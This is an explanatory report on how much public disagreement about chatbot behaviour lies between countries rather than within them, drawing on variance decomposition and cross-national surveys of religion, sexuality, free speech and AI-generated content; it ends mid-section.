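# How much of the disagreement about AI behaviour lies between countries, topic by topic

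## What it means for disagreement to lie between countries

People disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) systems should respond to requests. Some of that disagreement lies between countries, and some is among people in the same country. How much lies between countries matters to a company deciding whether to change how its chatbot behaves in a particular country, let each user adjust it, or give everybody the same product. The case for a national version is strongest where the people of a country want roughly the same behaviour and people elsewhere want something different.

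People may disagree about whether a chatbot should write a joke about a religion when a user asks for one, and about whether it should keep its answers short. On the religious joke, most people in one country could plausibly say yes and most people in another no. On length, some people want two sentences and others want two pages, but there is no obvious reason why those who prefer short answers should live mainly in one country.

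No published study appears to have measured, subject by subject, how much of the disagreement about chatbot responses lies between countries, so any ranking of subjects has to rely on indirect evidence. The nearest direct measurement concerns military AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, and about 5% of the variation in support lay between countries. Judging whether 5% is large or small requires further calculation.

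### Dividing disagreement into two parts

Total disagreement is all the variation in the answers of everyone surveyed, before anyone sorts the people by country. Statisticians measure it as variance, the average squared distance of the answers from the overall mean. It splits exactly into two parts. Within-country variation is the disagreement among people who live in the same country, averaged over the countries. The between-country part is the variation that would remain if every person gave their own country's average answer. The between-country share compares that part with the whole:

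between-country share = between-country variance ÷ total variance

Suppose two countries of equal size answer the question about religious jokes, and 90% of people in one and 30% in the other say yes. Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0. The overall mean is 0.6. Six people in ten are 0.4 above it and four in ten are 0.6 below it, so the total variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.24. Each country's average is 0.3 from the overall mean, so the variance between countries is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. The share of disagreement that lies between countries is 0.09 divided by 0.24, or 37.5%. The remaining variance, 0.15, is disagreement among people in the same country.

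The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of equally large countries. Its last two columns show how often two randomly chosen people give different answers.

| Support in the two countries | Country gap (points) | Total variance | Between-country variance | Between-country share | Two people from the same country disagree | Two people from different countries disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
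| 90% and 30% | 60 | 0.240 | 0.0900 | 37.5% | 30% | 66% |
| 55% and 45% | 10 | 0.250 | 0.0025 | 1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 98% and 94% | 4 | 0.038 | 0.0004 | 1% | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| 60% and 40% | 20 | 0.250 | 0.0100 | 4% | 48% | 52% |
| 98% and 78% | 20 | 0.106 | 0.0100 | 9.5% | 19% | 23% |
| 86% and 14% | 72 | 0.250 | 0.1296 | 52% | 24% | 76% |

Pairs of people are easier to picture than variances. If support is 90% in one country and 30% in the other, two people from the more permissive country disagree 18% of the time and two from the stricter one 42% of the time, an average of 30%. Two people from different countries disagree 66% of the time. So even with a 60-point gap between the countries, people from the same country disagree nearly a third of the time, and people from different countries agree about a third of the time. These figures also give the between-country share of disagreement.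 Two people picked regardless of nationality disagree 48% of the time, and picking both from the same country lowers that to 30%. The share is the 18-point drop divided by 48, or 37.5%.

With more than two countries, the between-country part is still the average squared distance of the country averages from the overall mean. Researchers have to decide how much weight to give each country. If the country with 90% support in the two-country example had nine times as many people as the other, weighting by population would reduce the between-country share from 37.5% to 24%. The share also depends on which countries are included and how the question is worded.

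### A large gap can go with a small share

The country gap is the difference in percentage points between two countries' average answers. News reports of international surveys usually give this gap, and readers easily mistake it for the share. If two countries are the same size and their averages are equally far above and below 50%, the share is the square of the gap. In the table's 60% and 40% row, the gap is 20 points, or 0.2, so the share is 0.04. Only 4% of the disagreement lies between the two countries, even though a majority in one approves of something that a majority in the other rejects.

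The between-country share of disagreement passes one half only if the gap between the two countries exceeds 71 points. This threshold is only slightly lower when the countries' average is away from 50%. Even if nobody in one country said yes, more than two-thirds of the other would have to. Few survey questions divide countries so sharply, so most disagreement will almost always be found within countries. That finding doesn't show that country hardly matters, because even a large gap between countries can account for less than half of the disagreement.

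The same gap can also produce different shares. A 20-point gap between two countries gives a share of 9.5% when their figures are 98% and 78%, but 4% when they are 60% and 40%, because there is less total disagreement in the first case. Researchers who study whether nations are drifting apart therefore measure differences between countries separately from disagreement within them. *Worldwide divergence of values*, an analysis of survey answers from 76 countries, uses one measure for the spread of the country averages on a survey item and another for how mixed the answers are inside a country. If both grow in proportion, the countries have moved apart but the share is unchanged.

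The ratio has several names. Geneticists call it *F*<sub>ST</sub> and use it to measure differences between populations, and anthropologists have borrowed it for beliefs and customs. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, liken it to the R² of a regression and to the intraclass correlation (ICC), the form survey researchers tend to report. A value near 0 means that people within any one group vary about as much as the whole population does, and a value near 1 means that nearly all the variation lies between groups. Beheim and Bell also note that the mathematics alone doesn't make 0.01, 0.1 or 0.6 "large" or "small". Judging that requires a theory of what depends on the number. For a chatbot, the relevant consequence would be how many people are satisfied with a global or a national default (the behaviour a user gets without asking for anything different).

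In the military survey, the precise share was 4.8%. A yes/no question would produce the same share if 61% of people in one country and 39% in another answered yes. Jungherr and colleagues used a seven-point scale, and their estimates imply that country averages typically lay about 0.3 of a point from the common average, while individuals typically lay about 1.25 points from their own country's average. This figure is weakened by its reliance on a single index of all six military uses. Before comparing averages across countries, survey researchers check whether the same score means the same thing in each place, and here the check succeeded only when the lethal and non-lethal uses formed separate scales. Pooling the six uses also hides whether one divides countries more than another, a comparison that a ranking of subjects needs.

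### Single answers, noise and averages

Published shares also differ because researchers treat different things as one data point, which has little to do with culture. People misread questions, respond carelessly, or would answer differently on another day. This noise adds to the variation within every country but seldom shifts a country's average by much, so it lowers the share of variation that lies between countries. If that share is 5% in a survey and a third of the total variance is noise, country accounts for 7.5% of the genuine disagreement.

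Averaging, by contrast, raises the share of variance that lies between countries. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used the framework of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores national cultures on dimensions such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. It found that 16–21% of the variance in these values lay between countries. But each data point was the average of a whole sample of respondents, and averaging cancels out the disagreements within a sample. For the countries with 60% and 40% support, replacing single answers with averages of 25 randomly chosen compatriots raises the share from 4% to 51%.

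Real samples are not drawn at random from a population (many consist of students or managers), so the distortion in the pooled studies is surely smaller than that. It probably still explains part of the gap between 16–21% and the much lower figures for individual answers. Taras and colleagues cite Hofstede's own estimate of 4.2% and a later reanalysis of his data that put country's share at 1–7%. The figures for individual answers are a better guide to what individual users want from a chatbot.

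### Three patterns behind the numbers

Two rows of the table describe different situations, although in both only 1% of the disagreement lies between countries. In the row with support of 98% and 94%, total disagreement is tiny, and two strangers will almost always give the same answer wherever they come from. A request for help with killing someone might fit this case, if nearly everybody wants the chatbot to refuse. In the row with support of 55% and 45%, every country is split almost evenly. Total disagreement is close to its maximum, and knowing a person's nationality barely helps to predict their answer. The preference for short answers may fit this case. A single worldwide behaviour would suit almost everybody in the first case but disappoint about half of people in the second.

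If 90% of people in one country support something and 30% in another do, the disagreement lies between countries, and only this pattern produces a high share. A low share can mean either that people mostly agree or that they disagree within each country, so it has to be read alongside the total amount of disagreement. Beheim and Bell illustrate this with drawings of an imaginary population of nine groups, combining overall trait frequencies of 10% and 50% with shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The drawings show that how common an opinion is can vary separately from how much it clusters by group.

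*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found disagreement among chatbot users within each of the five countries it studied. Participants chose among alternative responses to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. The study had labelled the responses on two scales common in research on values. One runs from traditional to secular-rational, and the other from survival to self-expression, or roughly from a concern with security to a concern with personal freedom. Each participant's score was the average of the labels on the responses they chose. Scores clustered around the middle, but in every country a substantial proportion of participants fell into each of the four quadrants formed by the two scales. Some of that spread must be chance, because a score based on a limited number of choices will vary even for someone with steady tastes. Still,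 a designer who knew only a user's country would often have guessed the wrong quadrant.

Many real questions mix the patterns. In the military survey, fully autonomous lethal force was the least acceptable use in all nine countries, but the European samples separated lethal from non-lethal uses more sharply than the samples in China and Taiwan did. The 5% figure doesn't show this agreement about the order or this difference in degree.

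### Which subjects are the candidates

People usually expect the between-country share of disagreement to be high for religion, sexuality and political speech, and low for tone, length, factual accuracy and the refusal of violent requests. These are all hypotheses, and some have better reasons behind them than others.

The share of disagreement that lies between countries may be high for religion, because countries differ widely in how many people believe and in what the law allows people to say about belief. Laws on political speech also differ, but parties and their voters disagree within countries too, so total disagreement could be very large and the share only moderate. The share may be low for accuracy and violence because people agree about them nearly everywhere, and low for length and tone because people disagree about them within every country. Almost nobody asks for false answers,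 but people can still disagree about which answers are true, so the agreement on accuracy seems secure only in the abstract.

Sexuality is a reasonable guess for a topic where a relatively large share of the disagreement about AI behaviour lies between countries. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compares people's answers across groups defined by gender, age, education, income, country and religious denomination. The groups overlapped by 93% on average on the study's index of shared responses, and the median difference between two groups was a twentieth of the length of the scale. Groups were least alike in their moral attitudes toward personal and sexual issues, and countries differed more on average than the other kinds of group. But the respondents were judging conduct, and someone who disapproves of a practice may be content for a chatbot to explain it.

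### Country is not language, religion or culture

The language someone writes in can be a poor stand-in for their nationality, though companies can detect it easily and may be tempted to use it that way. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), annotators from five countries judged whether the same English-language posts were hate speech, with five people from each country judging every post. The researchers compared the agreement between countries with the agreement between random groups of five, and concluded that chance could not explain the differences between countries. Labels were fairly consistent across the Anglosphere countries, but those from the other countries varied substantially.

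Religions cross borders too, and most countries contain several of them along with many people who have none. Whether country can stand in for culture is more contentious. Taras and colleagues argue that it can only if compatriots hold similar values and people in different countries hold different ones, and their results fall well short of that. Occupation did better on some dimensions. Sorting the samples into just seven occupational groups accounted for about half of the variance in the acceptance of unequal power. The researchers suggest that a Manhattan lawyer may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. *A New Way to Look at the Data* points the other way, finding that countries differ more from one another than income or education groups do. The two studies used different values, groupings and units of data, and the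 second did not include occupation as a grouping, so the dispute is still open.

Groups within one country can differ about as much as some pairs of countries do. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* reports earlier calculations from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey, in which the share of variation in answers was 0.10 to 0.20 between countries and up to 0.12 between groups within a country.

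*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) identifies gender, education and cultural region as the most consistent demographic predictors of the values respondents wanted an AI system to have. People with a graduate or professional degree more often asked for truthfulness and less often for politeness. Countries contain these groups in different proportions, which may explain part of any gap between countries. Jungherr and colleagues found that individual characteristics such as age, education, optimism about AI and readiness to use military force accounted for 48% of the already small variance between their nine countries.

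## What general surveys of values show about which subjects divide countries

Most social scientists who compare opinions across countries have studied one subject at a time, which can show that countries differ on it but not whether they differ more on it than on other subjects. A few have applied the same calculation to hundreds of questions on unrelated subjects, and they have found a similar order. The share of disagreement that lies between countries is high for religion and sexual morality, and low for personality, abstract values and opinions about science. These surveys were not about how AI should respond, so the order may not hold for chatbots.

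### Hundreds of questions, one calculation

Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”*, surveyed 8,883 people online in 33 countries that hold about two-thirds of the world's population. Nearly all were students, recruited through flyers from lecturers and paid about $20. The items came from measures of nearly 50 psychological variables, including personality, moral principles, individualism, materialism, nationalism and religious practice. The researchers left out three countries with small samples and calculated the between-country share of variance, which they report as eta-squared, for each of 281 items across the other 30.

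On the average item, 12% of the variance lay between countries. The five items about religious devotion averaged 34%, well above any other group. The figure was 39% for how often people attend religious meetings and for how often they pray, meditate or study scripture in private. Ethnonationalism, meaning reverence for the ancestors, heroes and homeland of one's own people, averaged 23%. Regularity norms, which are customs that people expect one another to follow but don't quite regard as moral duties, averaged 22%. An example is whether a mother sleeps beside her child well past the age of two. The eight items on family roles and obligations averaged 16%, and the four of these about traditional gender roles averaged 20%.

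The subjects that cross-cultural psychologists usually study divided countries much less. Country differences accounted for an average of 10% of the variation in answers to items on individualism and collectivism, 8% for a short list of basic values, and 7% for items on how strictly a society enforces its norms, the same as for personality.

These percentages are easier to judge as answers to a yes/no question in two countries of equal size. A share of 39% would mean about 81% of people say yes in one country and 19% in the other. The average share of 12% corresponds to 67% and 33%, and the 7% for personality corresponds to 63% and 37%.

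The between-country share can also vary widely within a broad subject. Ethnonationalism averaged 23%, but two items on a multicultural form of national identity averaged only 7%, so a single figure for nationalism would have been misleading. Politics was similarly uneven. The share was 28% for agreement that a country needs tough leaders to silence troublemakers, and 23% for trust that the government will always do what is right. Both items concern authority more than political parties. How a chatbot handles a request to criticise the government might therefore divide countries more than how it handles a dispute between two political parties over tax, though nobody tested that here.

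### How far to trust the order

Some of the high figures are partly due to how the researchers phrased the items. For the regularity norms, students described what people in their society do, not what they themselves wanted. People in the same place should largely agree about its customs, which lowers within-country variation and raises the between-country share. But 43 other items about how society works averaged only 12%, so phrasing can't be the whole explanation. The two religious items at the top also asked for a frequency, which leaves less room for interpretation than a scale of agreement. But the share was still 36% for an item on whether people try to carry their religion into the rest of their lives.

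People also use rating scales differently, with some agreeing with almost everything and others preferring the extremes. To remove the effect of these habits, Saucier and colleagues rescaled each person's answers to have the same average and spread. The share of disagreement that lay between countries fell from 34% to 26% for religious devotion and from 12% to 10% for the average item, but religion still divided countries most. The correction probably goes too far, since some people really do agree with more of the statements.

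Noise is harder to rule out. If people answer questions about religion more consistently than questions about personality, that alone would make the between-country share higher for religion. The researchers couldn't measure this because they didn't ask anyone the same questions twice. But the noise would have to be very large to close the gap. Even if half of the variance in the personality items were noise, the between-country share of the genuine disagreement would be 14%, still less than half the figure for religion.

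The reliance on students could bias the results in either direction. If students in different countries resemble one another more than the general populations do, the between-country shares for whole populations would be higher. Students may also be secular in some countries and devout in others while older people are devout nearly everywhere, which would exaggerate the figure for religion. Representative samples make the second possibility less worrying. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used World Values Survey answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries. Saucier and colleagues report that a question in that study about the importance of God in one's life had a between-country share of 30%.

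### Why abstract values have low shares

Fischer and Schwartz mainly studied value priorities, or how much weight people give to broad goals such as security, achievement and helping others. They used the World Values Survey and two other surveys with different questionnaires, one of 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries and one of representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries. People nearly everywhere placed high importance on values associated with autonomy, relatedness (close ties with others) and competence. Conformity was the only value that seemed likely to be shared within countries but not between them.

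Fischer and Schwartz conclude that strong claims about culture determining values are wrong. That seems right for values as abstract as these, but countries could still differ greatly in what their people think a value requires. For example, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, found that the importance people attach to family hardly varies between countries. Yet the students in the 30-country survey differed considerably by country on whether the father should be the head of the family. So a low share of between-country disagreement about a value doesn't guarantee a low share for the practical questions on which people invoke it.

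### What the World Values Survey adds

Palikot and colleagues made the broadest comparison by subject, without relying on students. They calculated the between-country share for each of 243 questions from the latest round of the World Values Survey, which 87,882 people in 59 countries had answered. Twenty judges sorted questions into seven subjects, and the researchers averaged the shares within each one. The average was 31% for sexuality and 26% for religion, the two highest. Migration and corruption both averaged 17%, though a few unusual questions distorted those two figures. The economy averaged 13%, science and technology 9%, and the qualities that people want children to learn also below 10%. No question had a share above 50%.

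The survey's best-known question on sexuality is about homosexuality. Respondents rate it from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), according to Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025). The 31% is an average over several questions, so the share for this one could be higher or lower.

The order of subjects was almost the same when Palikot and colleagues grouped people by region, town or broad cultural zone, but it was less stable when they changed the set of countries. Adding data from the European Values Study raised the number of countries to 88 and gave Western ones more weight, and the shares in the two versions correlated at 0.60. A subject's rank can therefore change considerably with the countries sampled, and a worldwide ranking may not apply to the users of a company that operates mainly in Europe.

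Agreement between countries about violence in general may not extend to particular kinds of violence. Serrano Montilla and colleagues (2020) studied attitudes that justify violence against women by their partners, among 81,516 people in 54 countries, and found that 16% of the individual differences lay between countries. That is more than the average for questions about the economy. It doesn't mean that most people in any country justify this violence, because the share would also be 16% if 99% of people in one country and 70% in another rejected it.

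These comparisons assume that a question means the same thing in each country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites a warning that the World Values Survey's broad value scales can't support meaningful comparisons outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Some apparent disagreement between countries could come from people understanding the words differently.

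### Distance, religion and change over time

The World Values Survey can also be used to measure how far apart two countries are overall. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) applied *F*<sub>ST</sub>, the geneticists' form of the between-country share, to its questions on beliefs and behaviour. They published distances from the United States and from China, along with an online tool for comparing any other pair. They also found that the United States is relatively homogeneous across its regions. A company could use these distances to see where its home market is a poor guide to users abroad. But each distance combines many subjects, so two countries might be far apart mainly because of religion while agreeing about much else.

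White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan found in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (2021) that members of the same world religion resemble one another culturally even when they live in different countries, and that people with the same level of religious commitment are also more alike. Part of the high between-country share for religion therefore probably comes from believers and unbelievers being unevenly spread across countries. A chatbot default designed for the majority in a devout country could suit many believers in other countries but annoy that country's secular minority.

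Disagreement between countries over sexual morality has been growing. *Worldwide divergence of values* covers 406,185 people surveyed between 1981 and 2022. Countries diverged most sharply on values that emphasise tolerance and self-expression, with high-income Western countries moving away from the rest of the world. The seven values the paper plots are the importance of obedience in children and the justifiability of homosexuality, divorce, abortion, prostitution, suicide and euthanasia. Wealth alone doesn't explain the change, since wealth per person grew by similar amounts in Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Neighbouring countries have become more alike, so a default for a whole region may make more sense on these subjects than it once did.

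### How closely Europeans agree with language models

Wightman and colleagues compared people's survey answers with those of language models. They used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. Its questions on values and opinions covered trust, inequality, climate change, gay rights, gender equality and personal values. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek the same questions in English, 20 times each, and took each model's most frequent answer.

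They then scored how closely each person agreed with each model. For each question, they divided the distance between the two answers by the number of options on the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If a model picks 3 on a five-point scale, someone who picks 3 scores 1, and someone who picks 5 scores 0.6. A person's overall score is the average across the questions that every model answered.

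Country of residence alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in these scores, with the other eight models between 15% and 22%. It explained at least as much as 15 personal characteristics combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. The widest gap between countries' average scores was 0.09, between Sweden and Bulgaria. The widest gap between groups defined by any one personal characteristic was 0.05, between Protestants and Muslims.

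Reweighting the samples so that every country had roughly the same mix of people by education, religiosity and so on hardly reduced the differences between countries. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. Living in a particular country evidently matters in some way that these characteristics don't capture.

The result depended heavily on the questions. Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 21 questions on personal values, which describe an imaginary person and ask respondents how much they resemble that person. For most models, country then explained much less, both in absolute terms and relative to personal characteristics. The researchers suggest that the broader questions may pick up a country's political climate and media. As with the contrast between family as a value and the father's authority as a practice, people's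 nationality is a better guide to their views on concrete issues than to their general principles.

The 7.3% to 27.8% range is the between-country share of variation in how closely people's answers match a model's, not in what they want from chatbots. Most importantly, someone can agree with a model about gay adoption without wanting it to express that opinion, or any opinion. The share also varied almost fourfold with the model used for comparison, although the people and their answers stayed the same. Two people with opposite opinions can get the same score, since answers of 1 and 5 are equally far from a model's 3. Each score is also an average of dozens of answers, which tends to raise the share.

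The table collects the main figures. Because the samples and measures differ, small differences between rows from different studies mean little.

| Subject | Between-country share | Measure | Sample | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious devotion | 34% | Average of 5 items | Students, 30 countries | Saucier and colleagues |
| Sexuality | 31% | Average of several questions | General population, 59 countries | Palikot and colleagues |
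| Importance of God | 30% | Single question | General population, 62 countries | Fischer and Schwartz |
| Religion | 26% | Average of several questions | General population, 59 countries | Palikot and colleagues |
| Ethnonationalism | 23% | Average of 4 items | Students, 30 countries | Saucier and colleagues |
| Regularity norms | 22% | Average of 6 items | Students, 30 countries | Saucier and colleagues |
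| Migration | 17% | Average of several questions | General population, 59 countries | Palikot and colleagues |
| Family roles and obligations | 16% | Average of 8 items | Students, 30 countries | Saucier and colleagues |
| Justifying partner violence against women | 16% | Attitude measure | General population, 54 countries | Serrano Montilla and colleagues |
| Economy | 13% | Average of several questions | General population, 59 countries | Palikot and colleagues |
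| Science and technology | 9% | Average of several questions | General population, 59 countries | Palikot and colleagues |
| Basic values | 8% | Average of 10 items | Students, 30 countries | Saucier and colleagues |
| Personality | 7% | Average of 40 items | Students, 30 countries | Saucier and colleagues |
| Agreement with a language model | 7.3–27.8% | Score averaged over many questions | General population, 30 countries | Wightman and colleagues |

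### From opinions about conduct to preferences about chatbots

A man who answers in the World Values Survey that homosexuality is never justifiable may still want a chatbot to explain the law on it in a country he plans to visit, or to give accurate information about HIV. He may object if it writes a love story about two men, and object more strongly if it tells his teenage son that there is nothing wrong with being gay. His moral opinion predicts his preference about the chatbot much better in the last of these cases than in the first. Devout users may also want a chatbot to say more about religion, when a designer might expect them to want less.

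How much countries differ over a chatbot's answers depends largely on whether people are thinking about the subject of the answer or about technology. If they have the subject in mind, preferences about answers on sexuality could divide countries nearly as much as sexuality does. If they are mostly thinking about what software should do, the share of variation between countries may be closer to the 9% for science and technology. In the nine-country survey on military AI, only about 5% of the variation in support lay between countries, which suggests a low figure. But military robots are very different from a conversation about religion or sex, and the European results suggest that concrete, politically charged questions divide countries more than abstract ones.

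A simple calculation shows how much can get lost between the moral opinion and the preference. Suppose that country affects what people want from a chatbot only through their moral opinion, and that the relationship between the two is linear and the same everywhere. If *r* is the correlation between them, then:

between-country share of the preference = *r*² × between-country share of the opinion

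The share for sexuality is 31%. If general attitudes to sexuality had a correlation of 0.8 with the chatbot preference, the share for that preference would be about 20%. It would be about 8% with a correlation of 0.5, and only about 3% with a correlation of 0.3. Correlations between a general attitude and a specific preference are often modest, so a subject could have the largest share among moral opinions and still have an unremarkable share when people choose between chatbot responses.

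Both assumptions could be wrong. Laws, schools and public debate might shift what a whole country expects from a chatbot, whatever its people think privately, which would make the share higher than the formula implies. The correlation may also differ between countries. *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* reports that people who value self-direction and pleasure find divorce more justifiable, and people who value tradition and conformity find it less justifiable. Personal values had a stronger influence in cultures that emphasise autonomy than in those that emphasise belonging to a group. If their influence varies even for divorce, a judgement closely tied to values, they are unlikely to predict preferences about AI equally well everywhere.

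No study appears to have directly tested whether people's moral views of a practice predict how they want a chatbot to handle it. A researcher would need to ask the same people, in several countries, what they think of the practice and how a chatbot should respond to different requests about it. The chatbot experiment that labelled responses as traditional or secular is a partial test, because it looked at what people chose. Asking people directly what AI systems should be allowed to say also avoids inferring their preferences from their morals.

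## Surveys that ask what AI systems should be allowed to say

In surveys about AI, people say what they want from an AI system without seeing particular responses. People are generally less willing to allow offensive speech from AI than from other people, and several of the countries most tolerant of human speech are among the least tolerant of deepfakes. Germans and Americans both want an AI service to be accurate and safe, but Americans attach more importance to both.

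### Stricter standards for AI than for people

In October 2024, the polling company YouGov and its partners surveyed more than 52,000 people in 33 countries for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression. *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) reports the results. Respondents said whether people should be able to say things that criticise the government, offend religion, offend minority groups, support homosexual relationships or insult the national flag. New questions in this edition covered what generative AI should be able to create.

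The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank, found that majorities in all 33 countries it surveyed supported free speech, on average, in the questions about people. Support for allowing AI content was much lower. In every country, fewer than half of respondents accepted AI content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the flag, the think tank's director, Jacob Mchangama, writes in FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*. Support was lowest for deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) of politicians, and didn't exceed 38% in any country.

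Americans are more tolerant of offensive speech from people than from AI. Reason's *Survey*, an article on the American results, reports that 80% of Donald Trump's supporters and 74% of Kamala Harris's would tolerate speech that offends religion. Yet fewer than half of all Americans would let AI produce such content. Mchangama told Angele Latham that a majority of Americans would let people insult the flag, but a much smaller share would let AI do it. Only 21.5% accepted deepfakes of politicians. That figure probably reflects worry about fraud as well as offence, since a deepfake can deceive people in a way that an insult can't.

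The AI questions that Latham lists concern offence to minorities and religion, insults to the flag, and political deepfakes. Her list includes nothing on ordinary criticism of a government or on homosexuality, although sexuality had the highest between-country share of any subject in the World Values Survey. Answers about human speech are only a partial guide to what people would let an AI say on these subjects. Since 2021, people in India, Lebanon, South Africa, the United States and Mexico have become more willing to let the government prevent statements that approve of homosexual relationships. Someone who wouldn't let a neighbour say such things presumably wouldn't want a chatbot to say them either. But people who would let the neighbour speak might still object to the chatbot, just as many Americans would let a person insult the flag but object to a chatbot doing so.

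### Countries may be closer together on AI speech

If no country exceeds 38% on deepfakes, two countries can't be more than 38 points apart. This limits the between-country share of the variance but doesn't determine it. Suppose the 33 country averages rose in equal steps from 0% to 38%. The overall mean would be 19%, and the total variance would be 0.19 × 0.81, or 0.154. The variance between countries would be 0.013, or about 8% of the total. If the steps started at 10% instead, the share would fall to 4%. If half the countries were at 0% and half at 38%, it would reach 23%, but such a split is very unlikely.

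Pew Research Center's *The boundaries of free speech and a free press* (2015) provides older figures on human speech for a rough comparison. Majorities around the world supported public criticism of the government, fewer people would allow statements offensive to minorities or religion, and very few approved of sexually explicit speech or calls for violent protest. Some figures for Indonesia were much lower than the highest country figures.

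The shares in the table are all calculated the same way. They are estimates from published percentages, and the researchers don't report them. The shares in the AI rows are too high because they are based on the assumption that the least tolerant country is at 0%.

| Question | Range of country averages | Share if 33 countries are in equal steps | Share if half are at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
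| AI: deepfakes of politicians | 0% to 38% | 8% | 23% |
| AI: content that offends religion or insults the flag | 0% to 50% | 12% | 33% |
| People: statements that offend religion | 26% (Indonesia) to 77% (United States) | 9% | 26% |
| People: statements that offend minorities | 23% (Indonesia) to 67% (United States) | 7% | 20% |
| People: criticism of the government | 54% (Pakistan) to 95% (Australia) | 8% | 22% |

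Countries probably differ by fewer percentage points on what AI should be allowed to say than on what people should be allowed to say. Americans and Indonesians were 51 points apart on whether people should be allowed to make statements that offend religion. No two countries could be that far apart when the speaker is an AI, and the actual gaps are surely smaller, because support in the strictest country is unlikely to be zero.

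It is much less clear whether the between-country share is also lower. If average support for AI content that offends religion ranged from 10% to 50% across countries, the share would be about 7%, compared with 9% for human speech. That difference is too small to mean much when the surveys are nine years apart and used different questions and countries. Support for AI content is also low nearly everywhere, which reduces total disagreement as well as the gaps between countries.

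Opinions about speech on religion seem to divide countries less than religion itself does. In the 30-country student survey, 34% of the variance in religious devotion lay between countries. For opinions about offensive statements about religion, the share would be only 9% if countries were evenly spaced between the American and Indonesian figures. Part of this difference comes from the method, because a yes/no question doesn't record how strongly people feel, which usually lowers the share. But believers in the same country could also plausibly disagree about whether to permit an insult to their faith.

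People come closer to agreeing about criticism of the government. Madhyamam's *India ranks 24th in global free speech support index* reports that about 90% of respondents worldwide would allow it in the 2024 survey, compared with fewer than 75% in India. If two countries of equal size had support of 90% and 75%, only 4% of their disagreement would lie between them. That is low for political speech, but the survey question covers only whether people may criticise a government, and someone who would allow that may not want a chatbot to take sides.

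### The countries change places

The countries most tolerant of human speech are not the same as those most tolerant of AI-generated speech. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, combines its questions about human speech into an index, with higher scores for greater support. In its *Global Survey 2025* (2025), Norway ranks first with 87.9, while India scores 62.6 and Pakistan 57.0. Yet India and Pakistan were among the countries most permissive toward AI-generated speech, while Japan and France were among the least, according to NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds*.

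The reversal is clearest for deepfakes. Venezuela, Chile and the United Kingdom ranked fifth, sixth and seventh on the index, all with scores above 80. The Wire lists all three, along with France and Germany, among the countries least tolerant of deepfakes. Skaaning and Krishnarajan conclude that opinions about deepfakes seem to follow a different logic from opinions about other speech.

It is uncertain what that logic is. People who are enthusiastic about AI in general may be more willing to say that it should be able to do things, whatever the subject. If enthusiasm is more common in India and Pakistan than in France and Japan, that would explain much of the change in order. Or perhaps people who can already criticise politicians freely lose little if AI can't help them, while people under censorship value a tool that is less restricted than they are. But the Venezuelan answers count against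 this idea, because Mchangama mentions that dissidents and journalists there have built AI tools to get around censorship.

A country's general attitude to free speech isn't a safe guide to how a chatbot should behave there. A company that relied on the index might make its chatbot more permissive in Britain than in Pakistan, although Pakistanis appear readier to accept AI-generated speech. Fewer than half of the people in either country accept AI content that offends religion, so a default that allowed it would lack majority support in both.

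National law isn't a dependable guide to public opinion either. The Business Standard's *People want free speech—for themselves* describes substantial public support for criticising the government in Egypt, Turkey, Russia and the Philippines, all of which tightly police public debate. A chatbot that refuses to criticise the authorities in one of these countries may comply with the law but disappoint many of its users.

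### Disagreement among Americans

Differences among Americans over human speech are comparable in size to some differences between countries. In the 2024 survey, 76% of Trump's supporters would tolerate statements offensive to minorities, compared with 54% of Harris's. This 22-point difference is half the gap between Americans and Indonesians in Pew's survey, but it accounts for only about 5% of the total disagreement among these voters if the two groups are equally large.

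The pattern depends on the subject. In both groups, 89% said yes to criticism of the government, and the groups were only five points apart on statements supporting homosexual relationships. A separate American poll by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, is closer to the choice a chatbot company faces. In May 2025, about 47% of respondents prioritised free speech in politics even if it meant tolerating some deceptive content, while 41% thought protecting people from misinformation was more important. A single national default would leave a large minority dissatisfied whichever side it favoured.

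Opinions can also change quickly. Justitia's *Who cares about free speech* (2021), which put a similar set of questions to people in 33 countries in February 2021, found that 71% of Americans aged 18 to 34 would allow insults to the flag. The figure was 43% in 2024. Opinions in most countries changed much less on most questions, but a company that set a national default from the earlier figures would have misjudged young Americans within four years.

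### What Germans and Americans look for in an AI service

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who also worked on the nine-country military survey, asked people about general aims in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). They surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States in March 2024. Respondents rated how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

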